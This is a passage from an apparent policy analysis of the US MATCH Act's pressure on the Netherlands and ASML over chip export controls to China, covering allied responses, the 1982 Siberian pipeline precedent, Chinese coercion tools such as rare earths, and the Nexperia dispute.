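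The June version adds that officials should consult allies when drawing up the list of equipment. It also lets officials keep their certifications confidential, so the Dutch government could align its policy with Washington's without publicly giving in. But outsiders could not then check whether a certified ally had adopted equivalent controls.

Some changes made the bill tougher. Under the rewrites, an ally could be found to have weakened its controls through its licensing practices as well as its published rules. BIS would also have to write to the chief executives of foreign toolmakers, presumably including ASML's, to explain the American rules and the penalties for breaking them.

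The longer deadline gives Chinese chipmakers more time to buy DUV machines. If the June version became law on 1 January 2027, allies would have until 29 August, or 28 October with the extension. China imported an average of 45 DUV machines a year between 2021 and 2024. At that rate, about 30 would arrive in 240 days and 37 in 300 days, compared with about 18 under the original deadline. The numbers could be higher, since customers would know a ban was coming.

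### Where the bill stands

The chip measures moved into the defence bill in the summer, and China objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House then passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). That vote is a poor measure of support for the MATCH Act, because it split largely along party lines and the Act has backers in both parties.

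A compromise version for both chambers, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), came out on 8 December. It includes the MATCH Act, Shepardson and Freifeld report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told them that the new version was softer than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can now buy. The article does not specify what was softened. The April and June rewrites indicate the direction of the changes, but negotiators may since have altered the deadlines or the equipment list again.

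As of 9 December, the bill was not yet law. The House could vote on it that week, but it would still need the Senate's approval and the president's signature. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for export controls, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

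Democratic senator Ruben Gallego had suggested that the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). But he said this before the compromise text appeared with the measure in it. A delay until 2027 would force supporters to start again, because unpassed bills expire when a new Congress begins in January.

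Sjoerdsma, who was in Washington to lobby against the bill, put its chance of passing at more than 90%, according to Nieuws.nl's *Sjoerdsma* (2026). The estimate is reasonable, although the minister may have wanted to lower expectations at home. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than six decades, and removing one measure from a finished compromise is difficult.

### The Dutch and European answer

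The Dutch government first tried to show that the MATCH Act was unnecessary. In June it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates supply chains for chips and AI, partly to reassure Congress that it was a reliable partner (Darroch 2026, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*). That month Dutch ministers made their second trip to Washington in a short time to discuss the bill, and NL Times described trade minister Sjoerdsma as irritated after the talks.

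The Dutch government hardened its tone in November with a warning to Washington that The Hague Insider's *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act* (2026) called one of the government's strongest yet. Parliament backed the government and set out its opposition in a letter. In December Sjoerdsma went further, telling reporters that the Netherlands "cannot accept this law coming into effect", as Darroch reports. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the law "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary given existing rules and agreements, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026).

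These objections are mostly about who decides, but finance minister Eelco Heinen has also disputed the American case on its merits. He argues that ASML's exports will not give China a technological advantage, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Finance Minister Heinen on MATCH Act* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the Dutch government's decision in 2024 to put older immersion machines on its list because they could help make advanced chips. Heinen could argue more convincingly that Dutch licensing already blocks the dangerous exports, but outsiders cannot check that because the ministry does not publish its refusals.

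The Netherlands has worked with Brussels, Paris and Berlin to turn the dispute into a European one. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, supported the Dutch position in early December, saying that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation. European support gives the Netherlands more bargaining power, since the United States trades far more with the EU than with the Netherlands alone. But other European governments have less at stake in ASML's Chinese sales, and it is unclear how much they would risk to protect those sales.

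If the law passes, the Dutch government plans to ask the United States not to enforce it. The request might work. American officials could decide that Dutch controls have "the same practical effect" as American ones, even if the two differ in detail. They could also approve individual licences or put little effort into investigations. The MATCH Act would oblige them to issue rules, but Congress cannot easily force them to pursue every violation.

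The EU could also respond with its Blocking Statute, a 1996 law that forbids European companies to obey certain foreign laws. The European Commission could add the MATCH Act to the list. But when the EU used the statute in 2018 to protect European trade with Iran from American sanctions, large European companies left Iran anyway because the American market mattered more to them. ASML would have even more reason to obey Washington, since it depends on American parts as well as American customers.

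A newer EU law, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, allows tariffs, limits on access to public contracts and other restrictions against a country that uses economic pressure to change European policy. Member governments would first have to decide, by a qualified majority, that the United States had engaged in coercion. They would then risk a wider trade dispute to defend sales that the Dutch government itself restricts on security grounds. The threat of countermeasures might still help the EU negotiate how strictly the United States applies the MATCH Act.

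### The case for compulsion

The simplest argument for the MATCH Act is that years of diplomacy have not closed the gap between American and allied controls, especially on servicing. Negotiations with no deadline favour China, which benefits from delay. The Dutch can reply that they matched most American rules on new machines within a year, but more than four years of talks on servicing have not produced a known Dutch ban.

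Supporters also argue that the bill would be fair to American companies. FDD Action (2026), a conservative foreign policy advocacy group, says American toolmakers face tougher rules than their Dutch and Japanese competitors. It adds that Beijing uses front companies to get around rules aimed at particular companies. A country-wide ban would make front companies much less useful, because no Chinese-owned factory could legally receive a machine.

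The fairness argument applies better to Japan than to ASML's main business. An American company that cannot sell an etching tool may lose the order to Tokyo Electron, but no American company loses lithography orders to ASML. American companies compete with ASML in measurement and inspection tools, though. They may also lose indirectly when ASML keeps a Chinese factory running, because the factory can then keep buying tools from their foreign rivals.

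The most important argument for the MATCH Act, as far as the denial strategy is concerned, is that it would make the controls harder for a president to trade away. BIS can now change most of its rules on its own, so the controls could become part of a trade deal with Beijing. The Trump administration has considered relaxing the chip controls, according to ChinaTalk. The MATCH Act would require officials to impose the controls, and only Congress could remove that requirement. Legislated controls also have support on the president's own side of politics. American Compass and two other conservative groups asked Republican leaders to keep the chip controls in the final defence bill.

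But this protection is weaker than it looks. A president who wanted a deal could accept a generous Dutch promise as equivalent, overcome the presumption of denial in selected cases, or leave violations unpunished. The law would make it easier for Congress to object to these choices, though Congress might not know about certifications that officials kept confidential. The House versions also expire after five years. In most forecasts, China will not yet be making 7 nm chips at scale with its own immersion machines by then.

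### The case against compulsion

The Dutch objection about sovereignty is partly one of principle. Sjoerdsma argues that the Netherlands decides its own export and security policy, and that an elected Dutch government answers for the consequences. The American reply is that the Dutch remain free to license any product that does not depend on American technology. But American rules can reach almost any machine that contains a chip, so the Dutch would have little of that freedom in practice.

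Forcing allies to comply could also weaken their trust. If Washington can change the terms for using American parts, allied companies have a reason to stop buying them. ASML could not quickly replace Cymer's light sources, but it and other European companies might avoid American suppliers in new products. The United States would then gain control in the short run and lose some of it over a decade or two. Supporters can reply that European companies have had this reason to avoid American suppliers since at least 2022, and that American chips, software and tools have remained very hard to avoid. The loss seems likely to be gradual, although a law that applies to most of a company's Chinese business would give it a stronger reason to switch than the earlier rules did.

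The practical danger is that Dutch officials would help less with enforcement. They might see no duty to help the United States catch repairs that Dutch law allows, and repairs are among the hardest things for the United States to track alone. They would probably still oppose the smuggling of EUV parts, even if they were angry at Congress, because they have their own reasons to stop it.

A wider ban can still be worthwhile if enforcement gets somewhat worse. As an invented example, suppose Chinese chipmakers want 100 equally useful deliveries and repairs. If current rules ban 50 and officials stop 95% of those, about 48 are prevented. If the MATCH Act banned 90 and worse cooperation meant that officials stopped only 60%, 54 would be prevented. The wider ban would do better as long as officials stopped more than about 53% of what it covered. The example illustrates why critics have to show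 that cooperation would get much worse, and why supporters should not judge the law by how much it bans on paper.

### The 1982 pipeline dispute

The United States has tried to compel its allies in this way before, over a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to western Europe. European companies had contracts to supply turbines and compressors, and many of the turbines used rotors designed by the American company General Electric. In December 1981, after Poland's communist government declared martial law, President Reagan stopped American companies from exporting oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The ban blocked new rotors from the United States, but European companies could still use the ones they had, and a French company had a licence to make more.

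In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies making equipment under American licences, including for contracts they had already signed. European governments called this an unlawful claim over companies on their territory. Britain used a law against foreign interference in its trade to order several companies to fulfil their contracts. France ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of an American company, to deliver its compressors. When the first compressors left in August, the United States barred Dresser France from receiving American goods and technology, and it soon penalised British, Italian and West German suppliers too.

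The American ban also led Sensor Nederland, a Dutch subsidiary of an American company, to refuse to deliver seismic equipment intended for the Soviet Union. In September 1982 a court in The Hague ordered it to deliver, finding that international law did not support the American claim to jurisdiction over a Dutch company.

Reagan lifted the sanctions in November and announced that the allies had agreed to study their trade with the Soviet Union and strengthen controls on strategic technology. France immediately denied being part of any such agreement. The pipeline was carrying gas to western Europe by 1984.

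The episode supports the critics. Compulsion united governments that had disagreed about the Soviet Union, and the penalties fell on allied companies without stopping the project. Reagan's position also looked hypocritical, because the United States was still selling grain to the Soviet Union. The Dutch can make a similar complaint today about American sales of Nvidia chips to China. McGuire says the December defence bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, which would partly address that complaint.

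However, the United States has much more leverage over ASML than it had over the pipeline companies. Those companies had rotors in stock and another supplier in France, while ASML needs American parts continuously. European governments in 1982 also wanted the pipeline because they thought it would make their energy supply more secure, whereas the Dutch government agrees that China should not have the best machines. It would be awkward for the Dutch government to order ASML to defy a ban on equipment that its own officials treat as sensitive.

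The MATCH Act would also be harder to withdraw than Reagan's sanctions. Reagan could end those as soon as they became too damaging, but a president could not repeal an act of Congress. This makes the threat more credible but a dispute harder to settle. But penalties against ASML could harm TSMC, Intel and Samsung, whereas the United States did not depend on European turbine makers for anything comparable. The allies also continued to jointly control technology exports to the Soviet bloc after 1982, so even a bitter dispute need not end cooperation for good.

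### Whether compulsion removes the fragility

The MATCH Act's effect on the fragility of chip controls depends on what the Dutch already control. Exporting EUV machines and the better immersion machines requires a Dutch licence today. If the law also put them firmly under American control, either government could stop a sale. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the Dutch loosen their controls and a 30% chance that the United States fails to enforce its own. If the two are independent, the chance that both happen is 3%.

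For repairs, generic parts and sales that the Dutch would permit, the American rule would be the only barrier, so the chance of failure would be the full 30%. Current rules already allow these transactions, so even unreliable enforcement would reduce what China gets. But the extra controls would depend on American officials being willing to punish ASML and able to find out what its engineers had done in Chinese factories.

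The risks of a Dutch retreat and of Washington losing interest are also probably linked. A Dutch government that resented the law might approve more exports and leave Washington to take responsibility for refusals. A White House seeking a trade deal with Beijing might stop enforcing the law, and the Dutch would then have less reason to keep restrictions adopted under threat. Compulsion therefore protects the denial strategy well against a Dutch retreat while Washington remains committed, but offers little protection if Washington loses interest.

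Under the later House versions, an early sign of how the law was working would be whether the United States certified Dutch controls as equivalent. Certification would mean that the pressure had worked if the Netherlands had ended most servicing of advanced factories, but if ASML's engineers were still working in SMIC's 7 nm factories, certification would mean that the administration had decided not to use its new powers.

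## How China can press the Netherlands

China wants looser Dutch controls, while the United States wants tighter ones, so American pressure could loosen them only indirectly. China has several ways to hurt a country that refuses its demands. It buys about a fifth of what ASML sells, refines most of the world's rare earths and packages many of the simple chips that European carmakers need. But it is easier to hurt a country than to change its policy, and China's attempts to change policies this way have had mixed results.

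### When economic coercion works

A government facing economic coercion has to weigh the threatened harm against the harm of giving in. If a Chinese measure would cost the Netherlands €3 billion, and the Dutch government thinks a concession on chip machines would do €2 billion worth of damage to its security and alliances, it should concede. But if it expects a concession to bring two more demands of the same size, the total damage from conceding rises to €6 billion, and it should refuse.

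*The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), by the political scientist Daniel Drezner, centres on this fear of later demands. Governments that expect more quarrels worry about gaining a reputation for giving in, so they resist even when resisting is expensive. Allies expect fewer quarrels and give in more easily. But governments are slower to threaten their allies, so they tend to use sanctions most against the countries least likely to yield.

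If Drezner is right, the Dutch should concede more to Washington than to Beijing under the same amount of economic pressure. Since 2018, they have tightened their rules several times after American requests and have not visibly loosened them for China, which fits this prediction. But the United States also has more ways to hurt ASML than China does, which could explain the same pattern.

Coercion works better when the target knows exactly what would end the harm. It should hurt the target a lot and the country imposing it little, or the target will expect it to stop soon. A target that can find other customers or suppliers has less reason to give in. For example, China restricted imports of Australian barley, wine and coal after Australia called in 2020 for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. Exporters found other buyers for much of the barley and coal, and China later lifted the restrictions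 without a major Australian concession. Norway conceded more. China froze relations after the dissident Liu Xiaobo won the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize, and restored them in 2016 when Norway promised not to support actions that undermined China's core interests.

Stopping a government from doing something new is usually easier than making it undo something it has already done. The economist Thomas Schelling called the first deterrence and the second compellence. A minister who drops a draft rule loses little face, but one who repeals a published rule under threat has obviously backed down. China would have to compel the Dutch to let it have an EUV machine, but would only have to deter them from restricting repairs or adding more tools to their export control list.

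China's public requests to the Netherlands are vague. *MOFCOM urges the Netherlands to stabilize semiconductor supply chains* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 China's commerce minister, Wang Wentao, asked the Dutch for a fair and predictable environment for Chinese investors and for stable chip supply chains. Neither request concerns a particular machine or licence. In the Dutch government's *Declaration of Common Understanding between the Netherlands and China* (2026), published in November, the two countries reaffirmed the importance of their consultations on export controls but announced no change to the controls. China may be more specific in those consultations, but outsiders would find that hard to know.

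China's clearest threat in 2026 was meant mainly to deter Washington. In April the commerce ministry warned that China would take "necessary measures" to protect its companies if the MATCH Act became law (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*).

### The Chinese market for ASML's machines

The Chinese government could order its chipmakers to buy less from ASML. The table estimates how much business ASML could lose. It uses IO+'s figures for 2025 and ASML's forecasts for 2026, taking the midpoint of ASML's forecast range for total sales.

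| | 2025 | 2026, expected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total sales | €32.7 billion | €44.5 billion |
| China's share | 33% | 20% |
| Sales to China | €10.8 billion | €8.9 billion |
| Sales elsewhere | €21.9 billion | €35.6 billion |

ASML usually breaks down machine sales, rather than total revenue, by region. If the 33% excludes servicing, sales to China in 2025 were probably lower than €10.8 billion.

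ASML's sales outside China are growing by almost €14 billion, or about 63%, mainly because of demand for AI chips. Even if China bought nothing in 2026, ASML would sell more than it did worldwide in 2025. Its machines are also in short supply, so chipmakers in Taiwan or South Korea could buy some of those China refused. Because of AI, China's purchases therefore give it much less leverage than they did two years ago.

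China's leverage could grow again if the boom ended. If ASML's sales outside China halved and its sales to China stayed at €8.9 billion, China's share of the total would return to a third. ASML might also struggle to find other buyers for its older models, and it can't shift its paid repair work on machines already in China to customers elsewhere.

Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, has estimated that a full ban on servicing in China would reduce revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%, IO+ reports. The lost revenue would be €6.2–6.7 billion on this year's expected sales, far more than the $1–1.5 billion that IO+ gives as the usual estimate of ASML's service income in China. Dassen's figure presumably includes machines that Chinese factories would stop buying if nobody could repair them. His estimate concerns American law, but it is also a rough guide to what a broad Chinese boycott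 would cost, since ASML would lose many of the same customers.

A boycott would also hurt China. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that Chinese demand for chipmaking equipment was still strong and that new factories should support it in 2027 and beyond, Zhang reports. Those factories need lithography machines, and Aishengna plans to build only 20 immersion machines in 2027. Some companies could wait, though. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+. So Beijing could probably withstand a short or partial boycott, but that is also the kind ASML could withstand most easily.

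The MATCH Act, a US bill, would further weaken China's ability to use ASML's sales there as leverage. Sjoerdsma told parliament that the bill could leave ASML unable to do business in China at all, according to Quell. China would then have no ASML sales to threaten, so it would have to put pressure on other companies instead.

### ASML's interests and the Dutch state's

Losing the Chinese market would cost ASML much more than it would cost the Dutch government. In the third quarter of 2026, ASML's net income was about 42% of its sales. If its Chinese business is equally profitable, its €8.9 billion of sales there produce about €3.8 billion of profit after tax. Most of ASML's shareholders are outside the Netherlands. If ASML pays 17% tax, the tax on its Chinese business is almost €0.8 billion, and some of that goes to other countries. The Dutch government spends well over €400 billion a year,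 so it could bear the loss.

The government also cares about jobs. Many companies around Eindhoven supply ASML, and in 2024 the cabinet announced €2.5 billion for housing, transport and education in the region, largely to stop ASML from expanding abroad. But as long as ASML can't make enough machines to meet demand, losing Chinese orders would probably not put many people out of work.

The Dutch also have reasons to keep the controls, such as limiting China's military power and staying on good terms with the United States, which protects the Netherlands through NATO. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, argues that selling to China isn't even good for ASML in the long run. He told the newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* that Beijing "will inevitably use these machines to build its own industry". ASML answers that refusing to sell would make China build that industry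 sooner.

Complaints from ASML are therefore weak evidence that the Dutch government is about to loosen its controls. ASML also has more reason to lobby for some kinds of loosening than for others. It has more demand than it can meet, so it would gain little from selling an EUV machine to SMIC and would risk American penalties. It has much more to gain from continuing to repair the machines it has already sold.

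The wider Dutch economy also depends on trade with China. Rotterdam's port handles Chinese goods for much of Europe, and the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, calls the Netherlands a "gateway" for cooperation with Europe (Zhang, *Dutch FM concludes China visit amid efforts to adjust China ties*, 2026). But disrupting that trade would hurt Chinese exporters. China sells the EU about €1 billion a day more than it buys from it (NL Times, *Netherlands tried to settle Nexperia, ASML disputes on trade visit to China*, 2026). After talks in Beijing in July, Sjoerdsma said the Chinese government was very keen to avoid a tariff war, and that this was new.

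### Rare earths and other minerals

China has a much stronger position in minerals. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which are used in the powerful magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. ASML's machines also use magnets to move wafers quickly and precisely. China mines most of the world's rare earths and refines more than 90% of them, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Other countries have deposits, but opening mines and refineries takes years.

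Since April 2025, Chinese exporters have needed case-by-case licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which are used in the strongest magnets. In October 2025, China announced controls on five more and on products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. This was the first time China had claimed such control over foreign-made goods, much as the United States does under the FDPR.

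China suspended the October controls for a year as part of a trade deal with Washington. On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension ran out, China extended it by only two months, to 10 January 2027. Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) reports that the extension also covers industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. China still requires licences for the first seven rare earths. It has also suspended limits on exports of other critical minerals to the United States, but to no other country, until 27 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

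A licence system lets China apply pressure without admitting it. Officials can ask a Dutch buyer's supplier for more documents or leave an application unanswered for months, and say this has nothing to do with ASML. The Dutch government would find it hard to prove otherwise, but the ambiguity would also make it harder for China to communicate a demand.

*Glädjebesked för EU* (Stenlund, 2026), citing CNBC, reports that in October 2026 the Chinese commerce ministry promised to keep approving licences for Europe whether or not the truce with Washington continued. The promise suggests that Beijing wanted good relations with Europe, though China could easily break it. It also separates European supplies from the bargaining between Washington and Beijing, at least for now.

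China may already have tried to use minerals against the chip controls. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its first DUV rules, China announced licence requirements for gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. Many observers saw this as a response to Western chip controls in general, although Beijing cited national security. The Dutch rules took effect that September as planned.

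China would struggle to cut off the Netherlands alone, because goods move freely within the EU and a German importer could resell its supplies to Dutch buyers. China can require buyers to name the end user, but checking thousands of small magnet shipments would be difficult. An embargo on the whole EU would do more damage and might lead other governments to ask the Dutch to compromise. But it might also unite those governments behind countermeasures, including the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument.

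An embargo aimed at ASML would delay machines for TSMC, Intel and Samsung. It would also delay machines and spare parts for Chinese factories, and ASML could serve its other customers first.

### Chinese penalties for obeying foreign controls

China can also punish companies for obeying foreign export controls. Under decrees issued this year, a foreign company that abandons a contract because of another country's sanctions could face severe penalties, according to IO+. Blocking rules from 2021 already let the commerce ministry forbid compliance with certain foreign laws and let Chinese companies sue for damages.

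Suppose ASML has a contract to maintain machines at SMIC, and the MATCH Act makes that work illegal. ASML would risk penalties in China if it stopped sending engineers, and much larger penalties in the United States if it continued. It would almost certainly obey the United States, because China can reach only ASML's local staff, offices, bank accounts and unpaid bills.

Dutch controls expose ASML to less of this risk than US controls do. China's blocking rules are mainly a response to laws that one country applies to trade between others, while the Dutch rules apply mostly to goods leaving the Netherlands. A contract can also excuse the seller if its own government refuses a licence. ASML might therefore face less risk in China if the Dutch government banned certain repairs than if the United States did.

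These laws are more useful for making American controls expensive than for changing Dutch ones. They could affect Dutch policy indirectly, because a Dutch company facing penalties in both China and the United States will ask its own government for help. The Dutch government could respond by seeking the American exemptions it already wants for ASML.

### The Nexperia dispute

The clearest example of Chinese pressure on the Netherlands involved Nexperia, a Nijmegen company that makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. It grew out of Philips's chip division, and the Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Wetzel (2025), in *Chip shortage puts German carmakers in a tight spot*, puts Nexperia's share of the global market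 at 40%, presumably for the basic chips it specialises in. Although these chips are cheap, carmakers can't finish a car without them.

In December 2024 the United States put Wingtech on its Entity List. In September 2025 it extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed company, which would include Wingtech's subsidiary Nexperia. The Dutch government was trying to get Nexperia an exemption. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* later described signs that Nexperia's director had changed the company's strategy in response to the threat of sanctions, without internal consultation. Nexperia also stopped following its agreements with the economic affairs ministry and restricted the powers of its European managers.

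On 30 September 2025 the economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, intervened in Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) says the order barred changes to the company's assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff for a year. The minister could also block or reverse harmful company decisions, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). The government alleged that the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, had improperly transferred assets, money and technology to a foreign entity. It feared that Europe could lose access to Nexperia's chips in an emergency.

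The next day, Nexperia's own board members asked the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes, to investigate, according to the law firm CMS. The court immediately suspended Zhang, appointed an independent director and put almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an administrator. The government says it had no part in this decision, and the court has said the minister's order played no role in its later ruling.

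China responded by blocking exports from all of Nexperia's Chinese sites. The ban was very effective because Nexperia sent most of the chips it made in Europe to China for packaging, and other suppliers needed months to increase their output. By late October Volkswagen was warning of production stoppages. On 29 October the European carmakers' association warned that factories might have to stop within days (Transport Topics, 2025). Honda suspended production at a plant in Mexico, and Nissan had enough chips only until the first week of November, according to World Auto Forum's *Automakers hunt high and low for chips as supply crisis worsens*.

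The block eased after President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, reached a trade deal that included a promise to restart Nexperia's exports. By 7 November Honda had heard that shipments from China had resumed, according to LexisNexis (2025). Beijing was still complaining that the Dutch had taken no concrete steps.

Karremans suspended the order on 19 November. In the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), he called China's measures to restore supply "a show of goodwill". The Associated Press' *Dutch government says it's relinquishing control of Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia* (2025) instead reported that the Dutch suspension was the show of goodwill. According to Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands suspends Nexperia takeover order as China eases export curbs*, Karremans also said Nexperia showed no sign of repeating the behaviour that had led to the order,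 and warned that the powers could return if supplies faltered.

Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia, because the court's measures remained in force. In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang suspended. Wingtech sued Nexperia in the Chinese city of Dongguan in May, demanding 8 billion yuan and the return of control. In August the Dongguan court froze 2.1 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and its equipment unit. Nexperia is now seeking about $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and others, as Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reports.

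The Amsterdam court went further on 11 November 2026. It ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in China and stop obstructing Nexperia's business, or face fines of up to €300 million, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). It also allowed its appointed officials to look for investors, who might buy a majority of Nexperia. Wingtech accuses the officials of planning an expropriation and argues that the ruling has no legal effect in China.

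The dispute has effectively split the company's Chinese part from the rest. The rest has partly recovered. Its revenue rose 9.3% to $389 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nieuws.nl's *Nexperia ziet omzet verder groeien na breuk met Chinese tak* (2026), and it is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. Wingtech has done much worse, with revenue down 93% in the first nine months of 2026 and shares down more than 70% this year.

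### Dutch resolve after Nexperia

A pessimist could conclude that Dutch resolve is weak. The government suspended an emergency measure meant to last a year after only 50 days, when foreign car factories began to run out of chips. China needed to put little pressure on the rest of the Dutch economy, because German, Japanese and American companies had their own reasons to want a quick settlement.

But the sequence of events suggests that the Dutch made a trade more than they gave in. Chinese shipments resumed because of a deal between Washington and Beijing, before the Dutch suspended the order. The order had also become less necessary, since the court had already suspended the chief executive and taken away Wingtech's voting control. China most wanted Wingtech to regain control, but more than a year later it still has not.

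The court's independence helped the Dutch, because ministers can bargain over their own orders but cannot offer China a particular court ruling. ASML's licences lack this protection because a minister decides them, although the EU list does protect the requirement to have a licence for the best machines.

The ASML controls stayed in force throughout the Nexperia dispute. The day after Karremans suspended the order, another member of the cabinet signed the regulation that completed the move of the best immersion machines from the Dutch control list to the EU's. The EU had already decided on its part of that change, so the signing showed little defiance of China. But there is no public sign that the Dutch tried to use ASML's licences to settle the dispute.

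However, this is poor evidence of how the Dutch would respond to pressure over ASML. China was demanding a change in the treatment of Nexperia. Even a government willing to give way on ASML would have kept the controls, because China did not require it to drop them in return for the chips. A real test would require China to demand a specific licence or rule change and back the demand with a similar shortage.

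The Dutch would have stronger reasons to resist a demand to loosen the ASML controls than they had in the Nexperia dispute. The controls also involve the United States and Japan, which has faced Chinese pressure too, and conceding would invite China to use the same method again. The United States could also punish ASML if the Dutch gave in. But a minister could concede quietly by approving a few more export licences, whereas the suspension of the Nexperia order was public.

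Relations with China have since improved. On a visit to Beijing in July 2026, Sjoerdsma compared them to a "bumper car park" and said the governments had settled their part of the Nexperia dispute. According to Xinhua's *China, Netherlands agree to help firms resolve Nexperia dispute* (2026), both governments agreed to help the companies resolve the rest. A Dutch government that wants calm relations might hesitate to add new controls, though Sjoerdsma also raised the forced labour of Uyghurs, a Muslim minority in China, on the same visit.

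Using the export block also made it less useful in future, because Nexperia is moving packaging out of China and its customers have a reason to keep larger stocks and find second suppliers. Replacing Chinese rare earths will take much longer, so China could probably restrict their export more than once.

### Beijing's own need for ASML

China also needs ASML, which limits how hard it can press the Netherlands. More than 300 of the company's DUV machines are in Chinese factories. Without ASML's maintenance, yields at these factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+. If China cut off European industry, the Dutch government could refuse licences for spare parts and repairs, and much of China's advanced chip production would suffer.

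The United States would welcome that response, since it has been asking the Dutch for years to end servicing at advanced factories. Chinese coercion is especially risky in 2026 because the Dutch government is defending ASML's right to repair machines in China against the MATCH Act, and a Chinese embargo would make that position much harder to justify at home. Beijing therefore has good reason to keep the Dutch friendly while Congress decides on the act.

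But mutual dependence did not stop China from blocking Nexperia's exports. China needed ASML just as much then, and the Dutch are not known to have threatened to stop servicing ASML's machines there. China's measures can also work faster. The shortage of Nexperia chips threatened car factories within about a month, while a servicing ban might take a year or more to do serious damage. A government under pressure from carmakers might prefer a quick compromise to a long dispute, even one it would win.

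China's need for ASML will also decline as its own machines improve, although most forecasts put large-scale 7 nm production with Chinese lithography in the 2030s. Until then, Beijing would risk a lot by demanding an EUV machine or the repeal of a published rule. It could more safely ask for quicker approval of spare parts or a delay to the next round of Dutch controls. The Dutch could agree to either as part of improving relations, and neither government would have to announce it.

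## Crises that could change Dutch policy

In ordinary times, China can probably hope for little more from the Dutch than faster approval of spare parts. It could get more in a crisis that changed what the Dutch government stands to lose. The Netherlands might fall out with the United States, the United States might bargain the controls away itself, or China might blockade or attack Taiwan. Recent events give some idea of how each crisis could start, but predicting how the Dutch would react still involves a lot of guesswork.

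### A rupture between the United States and Europe

The closest thing to a rupture so far came in January 2026, when President Trump was demanding Greenland, part of the Kingdom of Denmark. Several European countries sent small groups of soldiers there to support Denmark, and Trump threatened eight of them with a 10% tariff from 1 February. The Netherlands was one of the eight, according to the German broadcaster DW.

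The US and EU had already fought over tariffs in 2025. That April, Trump announced a 20% tariff on EU goods. Van Gerven (2025) pointed out in *Trump’s tariffs apply to ASML gear* that chipmaking machines were not on the list of exemptions, so American factories faced paying 20% more for ASML's. According to the Brussels think tank Bruegel, the EU prepared retaliatory tariffs on €95 billion of American goods, then suspended them after a deal at Turnberry, Scotland.

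The Dutch reacted cautiously to Trump's threat over Greenland. On 20 January the defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told parliament that all options were on the table, including the suspended tariffs, a halt to the trade deal, and the Anti-Coercion Instrument, the EU's law against economic pressure. Nobody mentioned ASML in the exchange, according to the full record in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragenuur*. Brekelmans also listed what the Dutch would lose in a wider conflict. About 80,000 Americans in Europe help defend it, Dutch forces use American satellite information every day, and Ukraine has no European substitute for American air defences. Trump dropped the threat a day later.

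### Proposals to use ASML against Washington

A European government could use ASML as leverage over the United States by withholding machines from American chip factories. That would hurt the United States without giving China anything. The government could also threaten to sell more to China, or ask for something in return for keeping the existing controls.

Forum voor Democratie, a Dutch far-right party, suggested a bargain of this last kind during the 2025 tariff dispute. In a debate recorded by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025), its speaker noted that ASML withholds its best machines from China at American request, and said the trade minister could use this as leverage in Washington. Ghori, an academic at Bond University in Australia, wrote in *Why the Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI’s future* that a subtle Dutch signal of willingness to break ranks on China could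 tip the world into a new order.

IO+'s *ASML, The Netherlands or the EU* describes an attempt to use European leverage to protect ASML. In October 2023, Laurens Dassen of the pro-European party Volt proposed a motion asking the government to invoke the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument over American limits on the company's exports.

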